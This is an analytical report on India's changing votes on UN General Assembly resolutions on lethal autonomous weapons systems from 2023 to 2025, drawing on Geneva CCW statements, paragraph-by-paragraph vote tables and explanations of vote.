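# India's votes on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly since 2023

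## How the UN came to vote on autonomous weapons, and what India wanted before 2023

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2013, for the first ten years mainly in Geneva, among the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons. Since 2023, the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, has also voted every year on a resolution about them. India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second in 2024, and voted for the third in the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes record each government's position on a subject where the Geneva talks have produced no treaty.

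### A weapon without an agreed definition

The definition above is a working one, because states have never agreed on any. *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhatt and Bharadwaj, 2024), an article for the think tank Carnegie India, compares several national definitions. In 2021, eleven states, most of them Latin American, proposed to cover any weapon that identifies and engages targets in response to triggers in its surroundings, without human intervention. France also required that the weapon be able to modify its own programming and set its own objectives. In 2018, China limited the term to fully autonomous weapons that nobody can stop once they are deployed. In 2022, Russia described LAWS as weapons of the future, not yet present on any battlefield. Some weapons now in use could well meet the first definition, but probably none meet the Chinese or Russian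 one.

India also defines full autonomy narrowly. *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), India's working paper for the Geneva talks, treats a weapon as fully autonomous only if a human is "out of loop" for identifying, selecting and engaging a target, all three together. India wants any rules to exclude weapons already in use that keep a human "in the loop" (approving each attack) or "on the loop" (supervising, with the power to step in). It would also exclude uncrewed vehicles, a term that, read literally, includes armed drones.

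Without an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a government can vote for a resolution on them while holding that it owns none and plans none, so a vote in favour does not show which weapons it would accept limits on. A government can also treat the vagueness as a reason to hold back, as Iran's delegate did in November 2023, telling the Assembly's disarmament committee that the draft resolution did not clearly define its subject. Some delegations in Geneva considered a working definition essential, while others thought the talks could advance without one, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). India has taken both positions at different times.

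### Geneva: the expert group and the rule of consensus

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols. Each protocol covers a particular kind of weapon or its remnants; one bans blinding lasers. *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024) points out that Article 8 of the convention allows the parties to add protocols. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore be a sixth protocol.

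The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto, even on small matters. When they set the calendar for 2019, Russia insisted on cutting the time for autonomous weapons from ten days to seven and got its way, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. At their meeting in November 2023, the parties could not even confirm their own rules of procedure.

Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013, according to *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, an issue brief from MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, according to Lawfare. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, chaired it in 2017 and 2018.

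Under Gill, the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". They include that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to all weapons systems, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since no one can transfer accountability to a machine. The group affirmed all ten "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so states could accept them without giving up their positions on a treaty. The final 2019 list has eleven principles.

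Bhatt and Bharadwaj credit India, as chair in 2017, with an instrumental role in leading the group to the eleven principles. That is roughly right, but ten of the principles date from 2018, Gill's second year as chair. Article 36 (2019), a non-governmental organisation that follows the talks, noted that the 2019 text added a single paragraph to them. North Macedonia held the chair by then. The principles also do not necessarily reflect India's national position, because Gill's task was to find wording that every party could accept, and India had its own delegation, which spoke in the general debate. Still, the last of the ten principles calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject because the convention seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations, and Indian ambassadors have repeated that sentence, with small changes, ever since. The 2018 report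 does not show whether the wording was originally India's or whether India found it useful afterwards.

Agreement became harder once the group turned from principles to rules. In 2021 it failed to reach consensus on any conclusions or recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That December the Sixth Review Conference could not agree to open negotiations on a treaty, though most of the states present wanted to. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible in *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021). Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign for a ban and is not neutral, but its account fits India's public statements at the time and afterwards.

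The mandate relevant to the later votes dates from 17 November 2023, when the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023). The last four words left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted opposite things could accept the same text. The group was to meet for ten days a year, preferably finish before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. That conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and gave the group two more years, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

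### New York: how a resolution passes

States frustrated with the talks in Geneva had meanwhile begun to look elsewhere. Seventy of them backed a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in 2022, and early in 2023 a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty. Sri Lanka's *6 march 2023 GGE LAWS Statement* (2023) welcomed both as important steps. In October 2023 Austria submitted a draft resolution to the Assembly, with more than forty co-sponsors. A majority could adopt it and no state could veto it, but it would be a recommendation that governments could ignore.

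A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and includes every member state. The committee debates for part of October, then takes up the drafts in clusters, with autonomous weapons under "conventional weapons". The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the verbatim record for 1 November, shows the order of business. Delegations may explain their votes before or after the voting. The chair takes up each draft in turn. If a delegation has asked for separate votes on particular paragraphs, the committee first votes on whether to keep each of them. It then acts on the draft as a whole, by recorded vote if any state wants one and otherwise by adopting it without a vote.

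The draft then goes to the plenary, the full Assembly. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the Assembly normally waits for the committee's report before making a final decision, and it reopens the discussion only if a third of the members present and voting want to. Usually they do not, and the plenary votes on the draft some weeks after the committee did. If the draft passes this second vote, it becomes a resolution.

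A resolution covers several points, so a state may vote one way on a paragraph and another way on the whole. On the same morning in November 2023, the committee considered a draft on the illicit trade in small arms. India abstained on one of its opening paragraphs, which the committee kept by 143 votes to none with 18 abstentions. Minutes later the committee adopted the whole draft without a vote, and India raised no objection. The separate vote let India register a reservation about one passage without opposing the rest. Russia announced that it would vote against the draft on autonomous weapons and against four of its paragraphs, but would abstain on the others put to a vote. Paragraph votes therefore often show more clearly than the final vote what a government objects to. A government may also give its reasons in an explanation of vote, but these are the reasons it is willing to state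 in public.

The totals in committee and plenary seldom match, mostly because different delegations are in the room. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons passed the committee by 161 votes to 3 with 13 abstentions, and the plenary by 166 to 3 with 15, according to Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. These totals cover 177 states in committee and 184 in plenary, and leave out absent delegations. Some delegations miss a vote and write in later. After a vote on cluster munitions in November 2023, Gambia and Haiti told the secretariat that they had meant to vote in favour, and Niger that it had meant to abstain, but the announced result stood. A government can also change its mind between the two votes. It is therefore safer to compare committee votes with committee votes and plenary votes with plenary votes. Even specialists can confuse the two. Bhatt and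 Bharadwaj give five votes against the first resolution in December 2023, but that was the count in the committee a month earlier.

### What India asked for in Geneva

India's statements before the first vote repeatedly addressed the choice of forum. In March 2022, Ambassador Anupam Ray told the expert group that the challenge of balancing military necessity against humanitarian imperatives "is best dealt with in this forum" (Ray, 2022, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray, Permanent Representative of India*). A year later, the ambassador made the same point first in a list of eight.

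India's position on landmines helps explain what it meant by balance. India belongs to the CCW's protocol on mines, which restricts them without banning them, but it has not joined a separate treaty, negotiated outside the CCW, that bans anti-personnel mines. In its October statement to the First Committee, India (2023) praised the CCW protocol for weighing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defence requirements, particularly of states with long borders". On 1 November its delegate used nearly the same words to explain India's abstention on the resolution supporting the mine ban. By analogy, a balanced outcome on autonomous weapons would regulate their use but leave India free to have them. India did not say this so directly, but little in its statements suggests it wanted anything stricter.

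India's answer on a legally binding instrument was "not yet". On 6 March 2023, Ray (2023), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, backed a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force, based on the guiding principles, and warned against "catch-all" condemnation of technologies that help a developing country grow. On 10 March, Ray doubted that there was "a critical mass of agreement on substance" to build a framework on. Indian ministries, the military, business and research institutions had to consider the proposals, and Ray would not promise an answer on a compressed timetable.

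India stated its position most plainly only in March 2024, after the first vote. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) said that India favours legally binding instruments in arms control "as a matter of principle", but that much more work was needed before meaningful negotiations on one for autonomous weapons. This set India apart from Russia, which told the First Committee in November 2023 that it opposed any binding instrument on these weapons, and put it close to the United States, which said on the same day that the time was not right to begin negotiating one. The difference has little practical effect in a body that works by consensus, where a state can block a treaty by calling negotiations premature every year. It matters more in an assembly that votes, because a government that has called negotiations premature can later support them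 without contradicting itself.

India's main reason for waiting was the lack of agreed definitions, and its position on this did shift. In March 2019 India (2019) told the expert group that a definition would help but that the lack of one should not be a stumbling block. Instead, it offered a list of typical capabilities, including the ability to move, track a target and launch an attack autonomously. By March 2022 Ray was saying that much work remained on definitions, and on 7 March 2023 Ray wanted them to have priority and called an agreed lexicon "essential" for the group to go forward. In August 2024 Ray said that India had "always maintained" that definitions must come first, but the 2019 statement is evidence against that.

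India may have taken up the definition problem to slow progress once a majority began to press for a treaty. The timing could also reflect the group's move from broad principles towards a prohibition, which needs a more precise scope. India did some of the work it called for when Ray asked the chair to compile the definitions that states had proposed, which the chair did that same month. Bharadwaj and Bhatt report that India drew a comparison with the convention on international terrorism that it proposed at the UN in 1996, which states have still not adopted because they cannot agree on what terrorism is. The comparison supports India's case for settling the definition early, but it also shows that requiring a definition first can delay a treaty for decades.

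India had earlier described the CCW as the appropriate place to discuss LAWS. In October 2023 it took a slightly firmer position, telling the First Committee that issues relating to LAWS "must be discussed within the framework of the CCW". Austria submitted a draft resolution that month to put those issues on the General Assembly's agenda, and India voted against it.

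## The 2023 vote against resolution 78/241

### What Austria asked for

The UN General Assembly plenary adopted Austria's draft, L.56, as resolution 78/241 in December 2023. The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), opens with nine preambular paragraphs (PP1 to PP9), which give the Assembly's reasons. Four operative paragraphs (OP1 to OP4) then set out what should happen next.

The resolution provided for very little action. In OP2 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on how to deal with the problems these weapons raise and on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to report a year later with the views in an annex. OP3 extended the request for views to international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. OP4 put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. The text does not open negotiations,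 create a new body or mention a new treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2023), a campaign coalition, pointed out that the Secretary-General had called on states that October to conclude a binding instrument by 2026, but Austria left the date out of its draft.

The draft also deferred to the expert group (GGE) in Geneva. The Assembly welcomed the group's "ongoing and valuable work" in PP5 and called in OP1 for action on autonomous weapons "in particular through" the group. Türkiye's delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors had amended the draft to emphasise the role of the CCW. No delegation asked for a separate vote on PP5 or on PP2, where the Assembly held that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

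### Two votes, seven weeks apart

The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

The General Assembly delayed its plenary vote on this and five other First Committee drafts until it had reviewed their budget implications, according to a United Nations press release. On 22 December it adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it, as they had in the committee. Niger switched from voting against to abstaining, and Madagascar and South Sudan switched from voting in favour to abstaining. Absences account for the rest of the drop in support, with 26 states listed as not voting in the Assembly's roll call.

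India gave no new reasons when it voted in plenary in December. The UN General Assembly's *50ª sesión plenaria* (2023), the Spanish verbatim record of the meeting, shows the Assembly's president reminding delegations to explain a vote only once, in committee or in plenary, unless they had changed it. India voted the same way both times, including on individual paragraphs, so its statement of 1 November has to be read as explaining both votes.

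### The separate votes

The committee and the plenary each voted separately on eleven paragraphs. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. Neither India nor Russia changed its votes between the two.

| Paragraph | Content | First Committee | Plenary | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP1 | International law, in particular the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems | 148–1–12 | 139–1–12 | Against | Abstained |
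| PP3 | New military technologies, including AI and autonomy in weapons, raise serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns | 151–0–11 | 139–0–12 | For | Abstained |
| PP4 | Concern about global security and regional and international stability, including an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation | 149–1–13 | 137–1–14 | Against | Abstained |
| PP6 | Note of a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies | 148–5–8 | 137–5–9 | Against | Against |
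| PP7 | Credit to conferences held in 2023, among them those in the Netherlands, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago | 147–4–11 | 136–4–12 | Abstained | Against |
| PP8 | Credit to UN bodies, the Red Cross, civil society, academia and industry | 152–0–12 | 140–0–13 | Abstained | Abstained |
| PP9 | Credit to the Secretary-General's efforts under the "new agenda for peace" | 152–0–13 | 138–0–14 | Abstained | Abstained |
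| OP1 | Urgent need to address the concerns, in particular through the GGE | 154–0–12 | 140–0–13 | Abstained | Abstained |
| OP2 | Request for states' views and a report by the Secretary-General | 150–0–16 | 139–0–14 | Abstained | Abstained |
| OP3 | Invitation to organisations, civil society, scientists and industry to give views | 152–3–9 | 139–3–10 | Abstained | Against |
| OP4 | Agenda item for the next session | 154–3–9 | 140–3–10 | Abstained | Against |
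| Whole | | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against | Against |

India voted against three paragraphs, all in the preamble. It was the only state to vote against PP1 and PP4, while Belarus, Mali, North Korea and Russia also voted against PP6. India abstained in every vote on the operative paragraphs, the only ones with practical consequences, whereas Russia opposed both the consultation of outside organisations and the agenda item. Judging by these votes, India objected more to the Assembly's reasons for the resolution than to what it requested.

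India was one of the few states that joined Russia in voting against the resolution, but the paragraph votes suggest the two were only loosely aligned. Belarus and Mali voted exactly as Russia did on all eleven paragraphs, in both bodies, while India did so on only five. India voted as China did on eight, although China abstained on the resolution as a whole. On the other three paragraphs, India voted against and China abstained.

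North Korea opposed preambular paragraphs 6 and 7 but abstained on the resolution as a whole. In committee, Niger abstained on every paragraph and then voted against the draft. India's final vote was therefore a separate decision from its votes on the paragraphs, and its explanation should account for that decision.

### India's explanation, reason by reason

India was the last of seventeen delegations to explain its vote on the draft. The one-paragraph statement by its representative, Ray, began with the argument, familiar from Geneva, that the CCW is the appropriate forum. This is a weak objection to the whole draft because Austria had written the CCW's expert group into OP1 as the main channel for action. India also abstained on that paragraph.

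Ray next said that the group's work should lead to common understandings, "particularly on definitions and on the characterization" of the weapons. Austria's draft did not define them, but it did not prevent a definition either, because any government could have sent its own to the Secretary-General. Ray's point makes more sense as an objection to the Assembly taking up the weapons before the experts had defined them.

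As a third reason, Ray objected to broadening the discussion beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems. The draft's title, OP2 and OP4 use that full phrase, but PP1, PP4, PP8, PP9 and OP1 refer only to "autonomous weapons systems", which could presumably include systems built to disable equipment rather than kill. India opposed or abstained on all five of those paragraphs, which is consistent with Ray's objection. But it voted for PP3, which is broader than any of them because it covers new military technologies in general, so a wide scope alone was evidently not enough for India to withhold its support.

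Ray's only example of a concept on which there was "no agreement let alone consensus" was regional stability. The term comes from PP4, which makes this the clearest link between India's statement and one of its votes against a paragraph. A majority of 149 to 1 could count as agreement, but with 13 abstentions, including China's and Russia's, it fell short of the consensus that the CCW requires. None of the other sixteen delegations that explained their votes objected to the term "regional stability".

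India also opposed regional approaches to arms control more widely. In the same session, it voted against a draft on conventional arms control at the regional and subregional levels (India 2023). The committee adopted that draft by 182 votes to 1, with India the only opponent, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023), a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. India may worry that a regional measure would compare its arms with Pakistan's without counting China's. Ray did not give this reason on 1 November, but the vote on the other draft at least suggests that the objection to PP4 was not improvised.

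The last reason was that "parallel mandates and processes" would duplicate work and waste effort and resources. This would explain the abstentions on the report and the agenda item, and perhaps the one on the conferences in PP7. Duplication is a strong word for a single report and one more debate. Türkiye's delegate expressed the same concern more carefully, as a risk that the resolution would lead to a competing process. That concern was reasonable, since an agenda item gives supporters a chance to ask for more the next year.

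None of this explains India's vote against PP6, and it explains the vote against PP1 poorly. India might have objected to the absence of "lethal" from PP1, but it can hardly have objected to the application of humanitarian law, which the Geneva principles affirm. PP1 and PP6 both refer to human rights, which Ray did not mention. Two years later, explaining its votes on a draft about military AI, India (2025) said that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, and that that subject lies outside the First Committee's remit. Either position would account for both votes in 2023, and they are probably the reason. But India did not give that reason in 2023, although Iran called the reference to human rights in PP6 inappropriate and Russia complained of an "undue focus" on human rights and ethics. Iran and Russia both abstained on PP1, which India opposed.

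### The same objections, different votes

At least eleven of the seventeen delegations wanted the CCW or its expert group to remain the main forum, but this preference did not determine how they voted. Six of the eleven voted for the draft (Australia, Japan, Pakistan, Poland, South Korea and the United States), three abstained (China, Israel and Türkiye), and two voted against (India and Russia).

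The United States took a position close to India's on several points. Its delegate called the CCW a "uniquely appropriate forum", opposed any parallel process and thought it too early to negotiate a treaty. Australia said much the same. Both nevertheless voted for the draft because they thought the Secretary-General's report could help the experts in Geneva, provided it included the views of all member states. Japan hoped that the report would bring new material to the Geneva talks. South Korea called the expert group the "central and unique forum" and warned against an arbitrary deadline, although the draft contained none. Unlike India, which treated the report as a rival to the CCW's work, all four governments saw it as a contribution to that work. They supported every paragraph put to the vote, including the two that India alone opposed.

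Pakistan voted for the whole text and all its paragraphs, although its views on the CCW resemble India's. Explaining a different vote that morning, its delegate praised the convention for reducing suffering without compromising the legitimate security interests of states. Pakistan also wanted the talks on autonomous weapons to stay with the expert group, but it disagreed with India about what they should produce and how soon. It wanted a new protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and it welcomed the draft as a way to hear from the wider UN membership.

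South Africa acted on the objection about duplication without opposing the resolution. Its delegate argued that the parties to the CCW had already made their views known and that the report would have substantial budget implications. South Africa therefore abstained on OP2, the paragraph requesting the report, but voted for the resolution as a whole. India could have done the same or abstained on the whole resolution.

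Three states with objections very close to India's did abstain:

- China said that new discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing process, and that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems", which are different concepts. It also wanted an understanding on definitions before any treaty talks.
- Israel opposed a parallel forum and wanted to keep the word "lethal", since dropping it would broaden the debate and slow it down.
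- Türkiye raised the forum, the shifting terms and the lack of a definition, and proposed starting with a code of conduct and confidence-building measures.

Between them, these three made every one of India's arguments except the one about regional stability.

Russia also voted against the resolution but gave more reasons than India. Its delegate rejected any treaty, opposed a moratorium, said existing law did not need adapting, and argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Russia also considered the draft one-sided and aimed at undermining the expert group. India made none of these arguments, and its record in Geneva, where it had called a treaty premature without ruling one out, does not suggest that it agreed with them.

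India's stated reasons explain why it did not vote in favour, but not why it voted against the resolution instead of abstaining. In November 2024, India (2024) again argued that the expert group was dealing with the subject, but abstained. Something else must have led it to vote against in 2023. One possibility is its unstated objection to human rights law, though Iran held a similar view and abstained. Another is regional stability, the only objection India put on record that no other speaker raised.

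### Three treaties India did not oppose

India's other votes that morning make the one on autonomous weapons look harsher still. The committee also voted on drafts supporting three existing treaties that India has not joined, and India abstained on each:

| Draft | Result | India |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 139–1–35 | Abstained |
| Anti-personnel mine ban | 161–1–16 | Abstained |
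| Arms Trade Treaty | 155–0–23 | Abstained |
| Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 164–5–8 | Against |

On landmines, India supported the "vision of a world free of anti-personnel landmines" and repeated its point about long borders. It argued that eliminating the mines would become considerably easier once affordable alternatives could do the same defensive job (India, 2023; the UN record garbles this sentence). On the Arms Trade Treaty, India said its national export controls already met the treaty's objectives and that it was keeping the treaty under review in light of its defence, security and foreign policy interests. India did not explain its abstention on cluster munitions.

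The Arms Trade Treaty draft called on all states outside the treaty to join, as Iran's delegate noted when objecting to it. India abstained on that draft but voted against the one on autonomous weapons, which requested a report. One possible explanation is that the three treaties already existed, so voting against them would have achieved nothing. There was no treaty on autonomous weapons yet, and the parties to the CCW were to settle the expert group's next mandate later that month. By voting against the first resolution on these weapons, India could warn other governments not to count on it if they moved the subject to New York. However, India never described its vote in those terms, and China gave much the same warning by abstaining.

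## The abstention of 2024, the vote in favour of 2025, and the vote of 2026

### 2024: talks in New York

Austria returned to the First Committee in autumn 2024 with 27 co-sponsors and a more ambitious draft, L.77. The Secretary-General's report, which the 2023 resolution had requested, had come out in August. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions in it from more than 73 countries, and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups.

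In L.77, which became resolution 79/62, the Assembly approved "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025 to consider the report and improve understanding of the issues. The consultations were open to all member and observer states, and to international organisations, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), they were to last two days and were the first mandated talks on the subject to include all states. The CCW binds only its parties, although other states may attend the expert group.

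The consultations were not treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch said this was because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed a mandate to negotiate. But the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to urgently conclude a legally binding instrument, whereas the 2023 resolution had not mentioned a new treaty.

The First Committee approved the draft by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots date the vote to 5 November. Russia (2024) dated its explanation of vote 6 November, but its delegate referred to the vote in the past tense, so the committee probably voted on the 5th and heard Russia the next day. On 2 December the plenary adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

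India abstained both times. The UN General Assembly's roll call for 2 December shows that China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye also abstained, as they had in 2023, along with six eastern European states that had not abstained that year, including Poland and Ukraine. Mali, which had voted against the first resolution with India, now voted in favour.

### Four paragraphs, three reasons

In 2023, Ray gave India's reasons without tying any of them to a particular paragraph. A year later, India (2024) named four paragraphs on which it had withheld support and explained why.

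India abstained on OP7 and OP9, saying that "parallel mandates and processes" would duplicate effort and resources. OP9 set up the New York consultations, and OP7 presumably also concerned work outside the Geneva group, since India gave the same reason for both votes. The objection was stronger than in 2023, when the Assembly had asked only for a report and another debate, because governments would now have to send delegations to a second set of meetings on the same weapons. Russia voted against both paragraphs. Its delegate saw no "added value" in the consultations and thought they could undermine the expert group.

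India voted against PP4, in which the Assembly again expressed concern about "global security and regional and international stability". The list of risks was longer than in 2023 and now included miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. India objected to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement" but did not name them. Regional stability is the most likely one, since Ray had singled it out the year before.

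India also opposed PP2, on the law that applies to autonomous weapons. The 2023 text already included human rights law, and the sponsors had added international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. India said that neither subject belonged to the First Committee. It had opposed the equivalent paragraph in 2023, but this was the first time it publicly gave a reason for its vote on the legal paragraph.

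India's objection about the committee's remit is procedural, and India has raised it on other subjects besides autonomous weapons. It abstained on a preambular paragraph of the 2024 draft on the Arms Trade Treaty because the paragraph quoted another resolution on matters that India considered outside the committee's purview. India also has a substantive objection on human rights law, which it set out in its 2025 statement on military AI. Moving the human rights paragraph to another UN committee would not have resolved that objection.

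Russia and India again objected to different things. Russia voted against ten paragraphs, six of them operative, and abstained on the rest of those put to a vote, including PP2 and PP4. India voted against PP2 and PP4. By its own account, it only abstained on two of the ten paragraphs Russia opposed. If that account is complete, India voted for the other eight. It may not be complete, since in 2023 India abstained on seven paragraphs without mentioning any of them.

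### A stronger text and a softer vote

In 2024, the sponsors conceded little or nothing on the points India had raised in 2023. They kept the reference to regional stability. They still switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", as Russia's delegate complained. They went much further on the choice of forum, moving from collecting views to holding meetings in New York. They also added a body of law that India considered out of place. On these points alone, India had more reason to vote against L.77 than against its predecessor, yet it changed its vote to an abstention.

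India did not explain the move. It repeated its 2023 arguments about the forum, definitions and scope, some of them in the same words. It did not thank the sponsors or mention any improvement in the text.

India may have softened its vote on the resolution as a whole because it now relied on the paragraph votes to record its objections. The form of its statement fits this explanation, but India could have done the same in 2023. Alternatively, the expert group's new mandate, agreed on 17 November 2023, may have reassured India that the Geneva talks would continue without a commitment to a treaty. The timing counts somewhat against this, because India voted against the first resolution again in plenary five weeks after the parties had agreed on the mandate. But governments seldom change their votes between committee and plenary, so India may simply have repeated its committee vote.

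The 2024 abstention brought India's vote on autonomous weapons into line with its votes on other weapons. In the same session, India abstained on the drafts supporting the mine ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, as it had in 2023. It was no longer opposing a resolution that set up two days of talks while only abstaining on resolutions that promoted treaties it had declined to join.

### 2025: what the sponsors changed

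Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 14 October Austria and twenty other states submitted the third draft, L.41. It had four operative paragraphs, compared with at least twelve in L.77, and did not provide for another round of consultations.

The sponsors then revised L.41 before it became resolution 80/57. The table compares the passages that matter most for India's vote.

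| Subject | L.77 (2024) | L.41 as submitted | Resolution 80/57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks outside Geneva | Consultations in New York in 2025 | States encouraged to hold "further exchanges"; no meetings arranged | Same as L.41 |
| Applicable law (PP2) | Includes human rights law and international criminal law | Includes both | Includes human rights law only |
| Stability (PP4) | "global security and regional and international stability" | Same as L.77 | "international peace and security" |
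| Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | To "urgently conclude negotiations" | To "commence negotiations", with his remark that the CCW's work is "moving in the right direction" | Same as L.41 |

The Assembly also directed the work back to Geneva in the operative paragraphs. In OP2, it stressed the urgent need to address the weapons "in the context of the objectives and purpose" of the CCW. In OP3, it called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's draft elements. In the preamble, it praised the group's "substantial progress" and the chair's rolling text, a working draft that the chair revised from session to session. Stop Killer Robots regretted the lack of further consultations and called the resolution "a modest approach".

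The revisions to PP2 and PP4 closely match India's objections. The draft that the UN General Assembly circulated in October still mentioned both international criminal law and regional stability. The sponsors must have changed PP4 before the First Committee voted on 6 November, since Stop Killer Robots quoted the new wording in its account of that vote. They had probably also changed PP2 by then, because India, in explaining its vote on that paragraph, mentioned human rights law and no longer mentioned criminal law.

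India (2025) voted for the draft and acknowledged "the efforts of the co-sponsors to accommodate our concerns", but did not say which changes it meant. It most likely meant the new wording of PP4, since in 2023 no other delegation that explained its vote on autonomous weapons objected to the reference to regional stability. The new phrase, "international peace and security", is standard UN language and does not lead readers to compare the forces in one region. Other governments may also have wanted the reference to criminal law removed, so its removal is weaker evidence of a concession specifically to India.

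The end of the New York consultations also addressed India's complaint about duplication, which India did not repeat. But India also did not object, at least in its statement, to PP12, in which the Assembly noted the 2025 consultations "with appreciation", although it had abstained on the paragraph that created them.

### Objections that India kept, softened or dropped

Human rights law remained in PP2, and India abstained on that paragraph, again on the ground that the subject lay outside the First Committee's remit. The 2023 resolution had contained almost the same sentence, also without criminal law, and India had been the only state to oppose it. Edits to the text, such as the removal of criminal law, therefore cannot explain why India no longer voted against the paragraph in 2025.

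India also left other objections out of its statement, although the sponsors had not met them. In 2023 and 2024 it had asked for common understandings on definitions and warned against broadening the scope of the discussion. Resolution 80/57 does not define the weapons, and the UN General Assembly still used the broader term "autonomous weapons systems" in PP2, PP4 and OP1. Definitions may have mattered less to India's vote than its earlier explanations suggested, or India may have been content to leave them to the expert group now that the Assembly was directing the work there.

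The sponsors also kept a reference to the 2022 Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies. In 2023 India had voted against the paragraph noting that resolution. In 2025 the reference appeared in PP8, alongside one to the Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, and India reported no objection to the paragraph.

Reaching Critical Will's list of results shows that the committee kept PP2 by 140 votes to none, with 9 abstentions, and PP4 by 143 to none, with 8 abstentions, so India did not vote against either paragraph. The list gives only totals, so India's vote for PP4 cannot be confirmed from it, but India's statement mentions an abstention only on PP2. The United States, Iran and Russia requested the votes on L.41, and India did not.

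India followed the same pattern on that session's draft on military AI, voting for the text as a whole and abstaining on PP2 and OP1. But its position had not softened on every conventional arms issue. It abstained again on the mine ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, giving almost the same explanations as in 2024.

### An instrument "without prejudging its nature"

In its 2025 explanation of vote, India said the expert group was formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", by consensus and in line with its mandate. India took these words almost word for word from the mandate of November 2023.

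In OP3 the Assembly described the same work but added that the parties should complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". India left that phrase out but did not have to reject it, because the Assembly had not specified what states would negotiate or when. India repeated the language of the mandate, which left the form of the instrument open, and so could support OP3 without accepting that the result had to be legally binding.

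The paragraph also posed little procedural risk to India. The Assembly addressed its call to the CCW's parties, who decide by consensus, so India could still block a negotiating mandate it disliked. It could not have done so if the Assembly had called for negotiations in New York.

Other governments attached more weight to the group's draft. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026 more than 70 states took that position. India's statement, however, still treated the elements as work in progress. OP3 was worded loosely enough for both sides to support, though it was also among the most contested paragraphs, with five states voting against it in committee and 13 abstaining.

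India's vote for the resolution is therefore good evidence that it accepted further work in Geneva and the possibility of negotiations, but weak evidence that it wanted a binding treaty. PP10 does not strengthen the evidence for the latter, because in it the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for such a treaty without endorsing them.

### The results of 2025

The First Committee approved L.41 on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

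Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution in plenary. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists these states but not those in favour. India is in neither group, so it either voted for the resolution or missed the vote. A vote in favour is much more likely, given its vote in committee less than a month earlier.

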